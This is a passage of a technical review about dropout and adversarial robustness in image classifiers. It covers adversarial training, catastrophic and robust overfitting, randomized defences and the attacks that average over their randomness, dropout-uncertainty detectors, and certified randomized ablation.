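Other researchers have been more optimistic about ensembles. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that ensembles outperformed single classifiers by 37% to 85% under the basic iterative method, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, one of its two attacks on ensembles uses the gradient of a single member, which tests how well attacks transfer but not how well the ensemble withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it.

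More recent defences train the members so that an attack on one transfers less easily to the others, instead of relying on separate training alone. *Learning from Peers* (2025) compares several of these defences, including DVERGE and TRS. Ordinary dropout training has no loss term for this, and its penalty on disagreement pushes the members towards similar outputs.

### Adversarial training on top of dropout

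Goodfellow's group obtained its one robust network by adding adversarial training to dropout. The loss for each image was half the ordinary loss and half the loss on a copy altered by the fast gradient sign method:

0.5 · J(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y)), y).

The program recalculated the altered copies throughout training, so that they always targeted the current weights.

Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary images, reducing the error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. The results table in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) shows that both networks used dropout, so the comparison measures only what adversarial training adds to dropout. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training, which suggests that dropout alone had not stopped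 it from overfitting. With adversarial training, its average error over five runs was 0.78%.

The error of 17.9% on attacked images is harder to interpret, because the same single-step method produced the training images and the test images. The group also found that images designed to fool the original network gave an error of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than images designed with full knowledge of the trained network. An attacker who knows the target should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the single-step attack was probably missing changes that would have fooled the network.

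### Starting with heavy dropout

Vivek and Babu showed that single-step adversarial training can fail. They tracked the loss on attacked images divided by the loss on the same images before the attack. This ratio should stay above 1, but on MNIST it rose at first, then fell rapidly, and dropped below 1 after about 2,000 updates. From then on, the network found the attacked training images easier than the originals. Training had changed the shape of the loss so that one large step overshoots its peak, as in the example of the pixel whose loss peaks at 0.1. Researchers call this gradient masking.

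Vivek and Babu attribute the problem to overfitting early in training, because the loss on a separate set of attacked images started to rise at the same point. Dropout is a natural remedy for overfitting, but placing it only after the fully connected layers, as is usual, was not enough. Placing it after every nonlinear layer, including the convolutional ones, helped, and a constant dropout rate of 0.4 worked best on MNIST.

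The best constant rate depends on the network, and too high a rate causes underfitting. They therefore used a rate that falls during training. At update t out of T, the rate is

max( 0, P · (1 − t/(rT)) ),

where P is the starting rate and r is the fraction of training after which dropout ends. On CIFAR-10, P and r were both 0.5, so the rate was 0.25 a quarter of the way through and zero from the halfway point. On MNIST the rate started at 0.8.

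The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The PGD attack took seven steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Single-step attack | PGD | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75% | 28.16% | 0.03% | 104 |
| Single-step adversarial | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 159 |
| Single-step with scheduled dropout | 82.01% | 51.99% | 45.66% | 187 |
| PGD adversarial | 85.70% | 53.96% | 47.23% | 820 |

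The network in the second row was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, a clear sign of gradient masking, and PGD attacks on it almost always succeeded. Scheduled dropout brought accuracy under PGD to within 1.6 points of PGD adversarial training, in less than a quarter of the time. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.17% to 88.51%, compared with 92.08% for PGD training.

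Vivek and Babu also checked that the new network was not masking its gradients. Its accuracy fell only slightly when PGD took many more steps, and black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average l2 change of 0.71 to fool it, compared with 0.10 for single-step training without the schedule and 0.88 for PGD training. The gain is therefore probably real, but the seven-step attack probably overstates the accuracy, since AutoAttack can give much lower figures.

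The same schedule could not replace adversarial training, since dropout in every layer did not make networks trained on clean images more robust. The schedule helped adversarial training by keeping the training attacks effective.

Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting and are still looking for better remedies. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) found that an L2 penalty on the weights, which can reduce ordinary overfitting, does not prevent catastrophic overfitting, and that limiting unusually large weights prevents it only partly.

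### Robust overfitting

Training against a strong attack brings a different problem, which Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting. When they trained networks with PGD, accuracy on attacked test images peaked partway through training and then declined, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test images fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

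In catastrophic overfitting, a network learns to resist a weak attack but fails against a stronger one, even on its training images. In robust overfitting, the network resists the attack on its training images but not on new ones, which resembles the ordinary overfitting that dropout was invented to prevent.

Rice's group did not test dropout, which appears only in their survey of earlier work. They tried other remedies on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, tuning each one. Early stopping keeps the version of the network that did best on 1,000 held-out images during training. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

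| Method | Final network | Best point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Only extra data combined with early stopping clearly beat early stopping alone. Of the methods compared, Cutout is the closest to dropout because it removes part of the input at random, and it still needed early stopping.

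Yang and colleagues noticed the omission and tested dropout with PGD training, robust self-training and TRADES. Robust self-training minimises a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images. TRADES minimises the loss on clean images plus β times the largest divergence that an attacker can cause between the network's predictions on an image and on an altered copy. This second term resembles the agreement penalty of Bachman and colleagues, but it uses the worst-case perturbation and applies it to the image instead of the units. The figures are again accuracy under ten steps of PGD.

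| Training | House numbers, no dropout | House numbers, dropout | CIFAR-10, no dropout | CIFAR-10, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial | 54.17% | 57.90% | 43.51% | 43.07% |
| Robust self-training | 51.39% | 55.22% | 41.75% | 40.24% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 54.37% | 62.41% | 46.63% | 49.01% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 58.12% | 63.24% | 48.58% | 52.32% |

Dropout improved robustness on images of house numbers with every method, by 4 to 8 points. On CIFAR-10 it helped TRADES and slightly hurt the other two methods. It raised accuracy on clean images in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.8 points.

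Yang's group emphasises that dropout narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, for example, the gap shrank from 49.9 to 44.1 points, but test accuracy did not improve and the network only did worse on its training images.

On CIFAR-10, Rice's group obtained 53.1% by early stopping with plain PGD training, slightly above the best result with dropout, 52.32%, under nearly the same attack. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different networks, but it does not suggest that dropout makes early stopping unnecessary.

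A more drastic form of random removal has also reduced robust overfitting. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) describes a method that repeatedly makes a network forget a random share of the weights in its later layers during adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked training images fell from 92% to 69%, and the gap between training and test accuracy under attack fell from 47.56 to about 12.54 points. These figures imply that test accuracy under attack rose by roughly 12 points. Dropout removes a unit for one example and then restores it with its weights intact, so it interferes much less with what the network has memorised.

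### What robust models use now

Recent robust models rely mainly on adversarial training and add other methods to limit overfitting. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes leading defences that combine adversarial training with heavy data augmentation, regularisation, weight averaging and extensive pretraining. Weight averaging makes predictions using a running average of the network's weights over many training updates. Like weight scaling, it yields one network, but it averages over updates instead of dropout masks.

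Where dropout fits is less clear, because "regularisation" could include it. The basic recipe for CIFAR-10 networks in *S2O* is ten-step PGD training for 200 epochs with a weight penalty. One of the methods it builds on, adversarial weight perturbation, changes both the weights and the image in the direction that raises the loss. In Bachman and colleagues' terms, this trains on a deliberately bad child model, whereas dropout would use a random one.

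For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four adversarially trained models. Three of them, a vision transformer, a ConvNeXt and a Swin transformer, were trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation. Standard training recipes for ConvNeXt and Swin models include stochastic depth, so the robust versions may well use it too. If so, it would serve to prevent overfitting in large networks, and the resistance to attack would still come from the adversarially altered images in training.

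## Dropout left on at prediction time as a defence

If dropout stays on when a network makes predictions, even an attacker who knows every weight cannot tell in advance which sub-network will classify an image. Several groups have proposed this as a defence. The first tests looked very good, but attacks that accounted for the randomness later defeated similar defences.

### Defensive dropout

Siyue Wang, Xiao Wang and colleagues proposed one version of this defence in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*. With dropout on, each step of an iterative attack follows the gradient of a different sub-network, so its direction varies from step to step, and yet another sub-network then classifies the finished image. The group sampled 50 gradients for one CIFAR-10 image and found that the gradients varied more as the dropout rate rose. They think this variance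 is the main reason the defence works.

The rate used for prediction need not equal the rate used in training. Their procedure for choosing it is as follows:

1. Train the network with dropout rates between 0.3 and 0.7, and keep the rate that gives the best test accuracy.
2. Decide how much of that accuracy to give up.
3. Raise the prediction-time rate from zero in small steps. At each step, attack the network with dropout on at that rate, and measure both its accuracy on clean images and the attack's success.
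4. Use the highest rate that keeps the loss of accuracy within the limit.

They tested the method on small convolutional networks, with dropout in one fully connected layer of 200 units for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the weights, the layer and both rates. Each attack targeted a particular wrong label and succeeded only if the network gave that label. The table shows success rates for the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a saliency-map attack, which changes the most influential pixels one after another.

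| Data set and attack | No dropout | Dropout in training only | Dropout in training and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 40.67% | 22.74% | 16.44% |
| MNIST, saliency map | 91.89% | 90.67% | 26.78% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 13.89% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 32.48% | 15.87% | 13.89% |

Against the weak one-step attack on CIFAR-10, using dropout only in training halved the attack's success rate, and leaving it on for prediction lowered the rate by only two more points. Against the strong attack on MNIST, dropout helped only when it was left on for prediction, which lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points.

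Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, also found that dropout training offers little protection against the Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST, the attack needed an average l2 change of 1.80 for dropout networks and 2.12 for ordinary ones. The averages were 0.14 and 0.12 on pictures of clothing, and 0.17 for both on CIFAR-10. Their training method, random spiking, replaces some outputs of the first layer with random values instead of zeros. It raised the required change to 0.31 on clothing and 0.32 on CIFAR-10, but did not raise it on MNIST.

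On CIFAR-10, defensive dropout cut the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 100% to 43.33%, with 77% accuracy on clean images. Wang's group compared this with stochastic activation pruning, a random defence by Dhillon and colleagues, under which 77.78% of attacks succeeded and accuracy was 76.39%.

These success rates make the network look safer than it is, because an attack that misses its target label may still push the image into another wrong class. A success rate of 13.89% therefore does not mean that the network classifies the other 86% of attacked images correctly.

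The attack may also have been easy to disturb. On MNIST, a dropout rate of only 0.1 at prediction time cut its success from 100% to 24.66%. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images tend to lie just across the boundary between two classes, and removing a few units can move the boundary past them. The attack's κ setting controls how far the target class's logit must exceed the others. Raising κ produces images that are changed more but are harder to return to their original class. Wang and colleagues do not report trying several values. Ge and colleagues describe a similar defence, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and takes a vote. It withstood the attack when κ was low but failed when the attacker raised κ slightly.

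### Stochastic activation pruning and hidden gradients

Stochastic activation pruning also switches off units at random, but it favours units with large activations. For each layer it makes r random draws with replacement, picking unit j with probability

s_j = |h_j| / Σ_k |h_k|,

where h_j is the unit's activation. A unit survives if at least one draw picks it, which has probability 1 − (1 − s_j)^r, and the network divides the surviving activation by that probability. Suppose a layer has activations of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and r = 4. The four units survive with probabilities of 97%, 59%, 34% and 34%. The most influential units nearly always remain, so the sub-networks resemble each other. This probably explains why Wang's group found that its gradients varied much less than those of defensive dropout.

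Dhillon and colleagues tested their method with a single-step attack that used the gradient of one random sub-network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, repeated the test with an iterative attack that averaged the gradients of ten random sub-networks at every step. They also had to correct for some gradients that exploded when divided by survival probabilities close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% when the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.015, and to 0% when the limit was 0.031 (about 8/255).

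Athalye's group calls such gradients obfuscated. The harmful changes to the image still exist, but the defence keeps an ordinary attack from finding them. Randomness can cause this, as can steps with no useful gradient or computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at one major conference in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The group defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

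### Why averaging works

The gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel varies between sub-networks, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Averaging k independent draws leaves the mean at μ but divides the variance by k, as in an ensemble whose members make uncorrelated errors, so the standard deviation falls to σ/√k.

The fast gradient sign method and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose μ = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and the noise follows a normal distribution:

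| Sub-networks averaged | Standard deviation | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.063 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.020 | over 99.99% |

With one sub-network, the attacker moves 69% of such pixels in the harmful direction and 31% in the helpful one, so the step has about 38% of its full effect. This rises to about 89% with ten sub-networks.

Wang's group argues for defensive dropout by showing that its gradients vary more than those of activation pruning, but an attacker can average the variation away. If the standard deviation is three times as large, the attacker needs to average over nine times as many sub-networks to get the same precision, which takes more computation but does not make the network more robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting an attacker to a few thousand steps is not meaningful, and that a defence is no stronger just because attacks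 on it take longer.

Iterative attacks also average over sub-networks to some extent, even when they aren't designed to. The Carlini–Wagner attack on defensive dropout took 100 steps, each of which could draw a new sub-network, and its optimiser keeps a running average of recent gradients. The low success rate may therefore be due less to noisy gradients than to the attack stopping just across the decision boundary.

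Neither Athalye's group nor Ge's re-tested defensive dropout. It appeared too late for the Athalye group's survey of conference defences, and Ge's group described it but left it out of the nine schemes they compared. Wang and colleagues cite the work on obfuscated gradients but describe no attack that averages several sub-networks at each step. Carlini and Wagner came closest to such a test in 2017, when they attacked a detector that uses dropout at prediction time and succeeded 98% of the time.

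### Repeated tries

Randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed more than one attempt. If an altered image fools 10% of the sub-networks, a single attempt succeeds with probability 10%, but the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. One success is enough to get a banned picture past a filter, whereas a network without randomness that rejected the picture once would reject it every time.

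The defender can prevent this by averaging many passes, but the average hardly varies, so the attacker has a nearly fixed target. The defender can also reuse the same mask whenever the same image arrives, but the attacker can then get a new mask by changing one pixel imperceptibly.

The attack success rates against defensive dropout do not show how much repeated tries would help. If 13.89% of the altered images fooled every sub-network and the rest fooled none, trying again would not help. If every image fooled 13.89% of the sub-networks, at least one of ten tries would succeed 78% of the time. The true pattern is probably between the two.

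Athalye's group also counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. This standard favours the defence, since an image that fools 90% of sub-networks would meet it only 35% of the time. Even so, activation pruning was less than 10% accurate at the perturbation limit of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues applied the same standard to a defence that randomly resizes and pads each photograph in one of about 12,500 ways. Its designers had tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of these patterns and had dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled the patterns, as they had sampled the sub-networks, and cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

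### How many samples each side uses

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analysed attacks on random networks geometrically. The attacker prepares a change δ with one set of random draws, and the network makes its prediction with another. If the classifier is linear in the image, the attack fails exactly when, for every wrong class,

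m / (G cos α) > ‖δ‖.

Here m is the correct class's lead over the wrong class, and G is the l2 norm of that lead's gradient in the network that makes the prediction. The angle α is between the attacker's direction and the direction that would reduce the lead fastest. If α is 90° or more, the attack fails however large the change. With m = 1 and G = 2, the attack needs an l2 change of 0.5 if α is 0° and 1 if α is 60°.

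The attacker can reduce the angle by averaging over more draws. In experiments with two CIFAR-10 networks, trained with dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.6 and with dropout left on at prediction time, accuracy on attacked images fell as the attacker increased the number of draws from 1 to 100.

The number of sub-networks drawn for each prediction made almost no difference to accuracy. With an l2 limit of 0.3 and an attack based on 100 draws, the network with a dropout rate of 0.3 was 42.64% accurate when it predicted with a single sub-network and 42.82% when it averaged 100. For a dropout rate of 0.6, the figures were 47.18% and 47.02%. Däubener and Fischer explain that averaging more draws narrows the angle α but also shortens the gradient, and the two effects cancel in G cos α.

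A single sub-network, the most random form of this defence, was as robust as an average of 100, which is almost fixed. Randomness in itself therefore seems to have given no protection once the attacker averaged. By Däubener and Fischer's derivation, the average of G cos α does not depend on how many draws the network uses. The attacker can never aim perfectly while the prediction stays random, as they emphasise, but this does not make the attack on a single sub-network weaker on average.

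The network with the higher dropout rate was about four points more accurate under attack. It also had a shorter average gradient (0.060 against 0.071), and a shorter gradient makes a network harder to attack whether or not the network is random. The comparison did not include a network trained without dropout, and its attack took only one step, although the effect of using more draws in the attack also appeared with 100 steps of PGD.

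### A checklist that can miss hidden gradients

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change do not always succeed.
- Random search finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger limit does not make attacks more successful.

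They warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a random defence was sound.

Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. It shows none of the five signs. Popovic's group trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten-step PGD. For the noisy networks, they also ran a version of the attack that averages the gradient at each step over several draws of the noise, 25 for the ResNet-50 and 5 for the transformer. The table gives accuracy when the noise is added to the weights, with one noise strength per layer.

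| Network | Limit | No noise | Noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Transformer, all ImageNet classes | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The network in the second row was six points worse than one without noise, although the noise had seemed to add almost ten points of robustness. All sixteen noisy networks did worse than their noise-free counterparts under the averaged attack. Some still looked better than the baseline under a one-step attack with averaging, so a proper test needs both averaging and many steps.

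The checklist probably misses this case because the noise weakened the attacks without breaking them. For example, ten ordinary steps still did more damage than one, so the checklist's first sign did not appear. Popovic's group recommends adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but cautions that even this may not catch every case.

### Later defences with dropout at prediction time

The same doubt applies to other reports of success. *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports 79% accuracy with dropout at prediction time against 23% for a baseline network under the fast gradient sign method, and 62.5% against 20% under PGD. On clean images, accuracy was 96% with dropout and 98% for the baseline. The dropout rates in three layers (45%, 3% and 7.5%) came from a search that measured accuracy on test images and on attacked versions of them, so the results partly reflect tuning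 to the attack. They would be evidence of robustness only if the attack averaged over the dropout masks.

*DDDM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines dropout with a model of how animals make decisions. The network runs an image through one random sub-network after another and treats each output as evidence about the class. It stops when the probability of one class reaches 99%, or after 25 passes. On CIFAR-10, under a 200-step PGD attack with perturbations limited to 8/255, accuracy was 5.24% without dropout, 35.87% with dropout alone and 36.76% with dropout and accumulated evidence. Accumulating evidence mainly restored accuracy on clean images, which rose from 86.88% to 89.30%.

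Chen's group criticises earlier random defences for hiding gradients, but their own attack settings include no averaging either. Other figures also suggest the attack was weak. With the dropout rates that worked best against PGD, their network was 68.46% accurate under attack without training on attacked images. The best adversarially trained network in Yang and colleagues' comparison reached only 52.32% with the same perturbation limit. Yang's undefended network also fell to 0.00% after ten attack steps, while Chen's undefended network still got 5.24% right after 200.

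### Disagreement as a warning

Dropout at prediction time may also help to detect attacked images, even if it cannot classify them correctly. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed running each image through many random sub-networks and rejecting it if they disagree too much. Their hope was that sub-networks would agree on natural images and disagree on altered ones. The measure of disagreement is

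U(x) = (1/L) Σ_i ‖F_i(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ_i F_i(x)‖²,

where F_i(x) is the list of class probabilities from pass i, L is the number of passes and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. This equals the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes. If half of the passes give two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.5 and 0.5, then U is 0.08. If they give 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.85 and 0.15, it is 0.005. With a threshold of 0.02, the detector would reject the first image and accept the second.

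Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including this dropout detector with 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02. On MNIST it detected 96% of images made by the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks, while rejecting fewer than 1% of natural images. It detected 75% of the images made by their own stronger attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, when that attack was prepared without knowledge of the detector.

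They then attacked the detector deliberately. They first added an extra "attacked image" class to the network, with a score that depended on U, and searched for images that avoided that class. The detector still caught 60% of these. The search could not balance evading the detector against keeping the change small, because U depends on probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude.

The second attempt did not use U at all. Carlini and Wagner drew K masks, kept them fixed, and minimised the size of the change together with the total loss

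Σ_j max( max_{i≠t} Z_j(x′)_i − Z_j(x′)_t, −κ ),

where Z_j(x′) is the list of logits that sub-network j gives the altered image and t is the target class. Each term falls as the target class gains on its closest rival in that sub-network. If K is large enough, an image that fools all the chosen sub-networks will probably fool the others too. They then agree on the wrong answer, U is small and the detector accepts the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

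The randomness did force the attacker to make larger changes. The average l2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people could begin to notice it, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where they still could not. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 1.1 is about 5/255 per value. This is within the 8/255 limit researchers normally test, so a network can still be vulnerable at that limit even when the required change grows fivefold.

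This was the largest increase from any of the ten detectors, and this detector was the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not regard as completely broken. They attribute the increase to the need to fool many sub-networks at once, which they found was about as hard as fooling a separate network whose weights the attacker cannot see. Images built this way also fooled a second network trained on different data 90% of the time. In 2017 they considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work, but said it would need a way to stop attacks from transferring between models.

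### Where dropout uncertainty fails

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) examines which kind of uncertainty a detector should use. Entropy, −Σ_c P(c) log P(c), measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of the average prediction is high whenever the network is unsure for any reason. Mutual information is this entropy minus the average entropy of the separate dropout passes, which leaves only the uncertainty due to disagreement between passes.

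For example, an image might look equally like a 1 and a 7. If every sub-network gives both digits a probability of 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and the mutual information is 0, because the sub-networks all make the same prediction. If half of them instead predict a 1 with probability 1 and half predict a 7 with probability 1, the average prediction is the same, but the mutual information is 0.69. Only the second case suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Smith and Gal showed that the variance Feinman's group used is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series for the mutual information, which may explain why it worked.

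To see where dropout's uncertainty goes wrong, they compressed MNIST images to two numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a short code. They then turned every point of the resulting plane back into an image and measured the mutual information. It was low near the training digits, as it should be, but it was also low in "holes" far from any digit, which an attacker can look for. In these holes the classifier was confident about meaningless images, and it labelled one of them a 2.

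Smith and Gal suggest that the holes appear because dropout varies the weights around a single solution. This fits the findings of Fort and colleagues, whose dropout samples all stayed close to the original network. Smith and Gal filled some of the holes by combining the passes of several dropout networks, each trained from different starting weights, but left developing this into a defence to future work.

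In a companion paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that a classifier has no adversarial examples, which they define as confident mistakes, if it meets two conditions. Its answers must not change under any transformation that leaves the true class unchanged, and it must be uncertain about every input far from the training data and its transformed copies. An idealised Bayesian neural network meets both conditions. Dropout only approximates such a network, and it violates the second condition because its uncertainty has holes, regions far from the data where the network is still confident. Gal and Smith used these holes to design an attack on dropout networks that needs no gradients, so hiding the gradients would not stop it.

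Detection was weaker on realistic photographs. Smith and Gal retrained the last layer of a ResNet to tell cats from dogs, with dropout only before that layer, and averaged 20 passes. They tested how well each measure separated attacked images from natural and randomly noisy ones, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Mutual information scored 0.73 against the basic iterative method at the smaller of two perturbation limits, 0.66 against a variant with momentum and 0.56 against a one-step attack. Entropy scored 0.07 against the basic iterative method, because the network was more confident about attacked images than about natural ones.

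Smith and Gal conclude that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones but do not make a convincing defence on their own. Their cats-and-dogs results do not support the claim that dropout networks are harder to attack. With the same weights, the basic iterative method changed the label of 75.7% of images with dropout off and 90.0% with dropout on. The network was also less accurate on these photographs with dropout on, which Smith and Gal tentatively attribute to a high dropout rate.

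## Random deletion of inputs with a provable guarantee

The defences that left dropout on at prediction time failed once attackers averaged over the randomness. Randomised ablation, another kind of random deletion, comes with a proof that covers every attack that changes up to a certain number of pixels by any amount (an l0 limit). Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, delete most of an image's pixels at random, classify what remains, repeat this thousands of times and take a majority vote.

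Randomly deleting inputs creates a pseudo-ensemble in which the noise acts only on the input. Every child has the same weights and keeps all its units, but receives a different small part of the image. If each child receives 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, there are about 10^73 children.

### How many votes an attacker can change

Suppose an image has d pixels, each child receives k of them, and an attacker changes r pixels. C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d.

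1. Of the C(d, k) possible choices, C(d − r, k) avoid all the changed pixels. A random child therefore sees at least one changed pixel with probability Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k).
2. A child that sees no changed pixel receives exactly the same input as before the attack, so it gives the same answer.
3. The attack can therefore change at most a share Δ of the votes. In the worst case, all of these votes were for the winning class and the attack takes every one of them away.
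4. If the winner's share was above 0.5 + Δ, it is still above one half after the attack, so the majority vote does not change.

If an image has five pixels, each child keeps two of them, and an attacker changes one pixel, then four of the ten possible children include the changed pixel, so Δ = 0.4. If the classifier assigns all ten children the same class before the attack, it still assigns at least six of them that class afterwards.

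For MNIST with k = 45 and r = 8 changed pixels, Δ is about 0.378, so a prediction with a vote share above about 0.878 is guaranteed not to change. The required share rises to 0.914 for nine changed pixels. For twelve, Δ exceeds 0.5, so even a unanimous vote does not guarantee the prediction.

The proof makes no assumption about the network or the attacker's method, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the weights. Hiding the gradients would not strengthen it.

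A second version of the guarantee compares the winning class with the runner-up and requires a lead of more than 2Δ. If the winner has 80% of the votes and no other class has more than 3%, an attack on eight pixels leaves the winner with at least 42.2% and any other class with at most 40.8%. This version requires estimating every class's share, and the estimates are less precise when there are many classes.

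### Estimating the share from samples

Running all 10^73 children is impossible, so Levine and Feizi estimate the winning class's share in two stages. They run 1,000 random children to find the most popular class, then 10,000 new ones to measure its share. From the second count they calculate a lower limit that has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true share. If 9,000 of the 10,000 children predict that class, the lower limit is about 0.895, which is enough to certify the prediction against eight changed pixels but not nine.

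Certifying an image therefore takes 11,000 runs of the network. An ordinary prediction uses 10,000 runs, and the classifier abstains if the vote is too close to call. For MNIST and ImageNet, Levine and Feizi repeated the certification with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, and the median results did not change.

The network must also learn to classify images with most pixels deleted, so it trains on images with the same number deleted. Ordinary dropout sets a deleted pixel to zero, making it identical to a black pixel. Levine and Feizi instead give each greyscale pixel two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s, and encode a deleted pixel as two zeros, which no real pixel has.

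### Certified results on images

Certified accuracy at r pixels is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that changing up to r pixels won't change the label. Levine and Feizi summarise it by the median certified robustness, the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

Keeping more pixels makes each child more accurate but also lets more children see the attack. The table shows this trade-off on MNIST.

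| Pixels kept | Vote share needed against 8 changed pixels | Accuracy | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 32.32% | none |
| 25 | 0.73 | 93.05% | 5 pixels |
| 45 | 0.88 | 96.72% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | impossible | 98.75% | 4 pixels |

Accuracy fell much more on photographs. This table gives the results for k = 45 on MNIST and for comparable settings on the other two data sets. The ImageNet figures come from 400 test images.

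| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy with deletion | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.72% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.02% | 78.25% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.15% | 61.00% | 16 pixels |

The ImageNet median is low partly because the classifier gets 39% of the images wrong. Among the images it classifies correctly, the median guarantee covers 33 pixels.

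The guarantee is only a lower limit, so the classifier may withstand larger attacks. Levine and Feizi attacked 275 MNIST images with a black-box method that searches for the fewest pixels needed to change the answer. The median was 31 pixels for randomised ablation, 22 for the best earlier defence, 9 for an ordinary network and 4 for a network adversarially trained against l-infinity changes. The true median for randomised ablation lies between the 8 pixels guaranteed by the proof and the 31 found by this attack.

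Random deletion did not prevent overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with 75 pixels of each image kept, the network correctly classified 99.33% of the training images but only 74.08% of the test images, even though training almost never repeated the same deletion. Dropout had also failed to prevent overfitting on the Toronto group's smallest training sets.

Marking which pixels are missing also matters. A similar method that Lee and colleagues published in the same year replaces pixels with random values, and its median guarantee was 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi calculate that, for images of ImageNet size, a child receives more than twice as much information about the original image when missing pixels are marked as when they are replaced with random values.

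### Why dropping hidden units gives no such guarantee

Step 2 of the proof fails for dropout on hidden units, because every child then receives the whole altered image. Suppose a changed pixel feeds all 800 units of the first hidden layer and p = 0.5. The change has no effect on a child only if dropout removes all 800 units, which has probability 1 in 2^800. The attack can therefore influence almost every vote.

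The same counting argument gives a guarantee for hidden dropout, but only against changes to the hidden units themselves. If a fault altered only a few units in the layer, some child models would drop all of those units and be unaffected.

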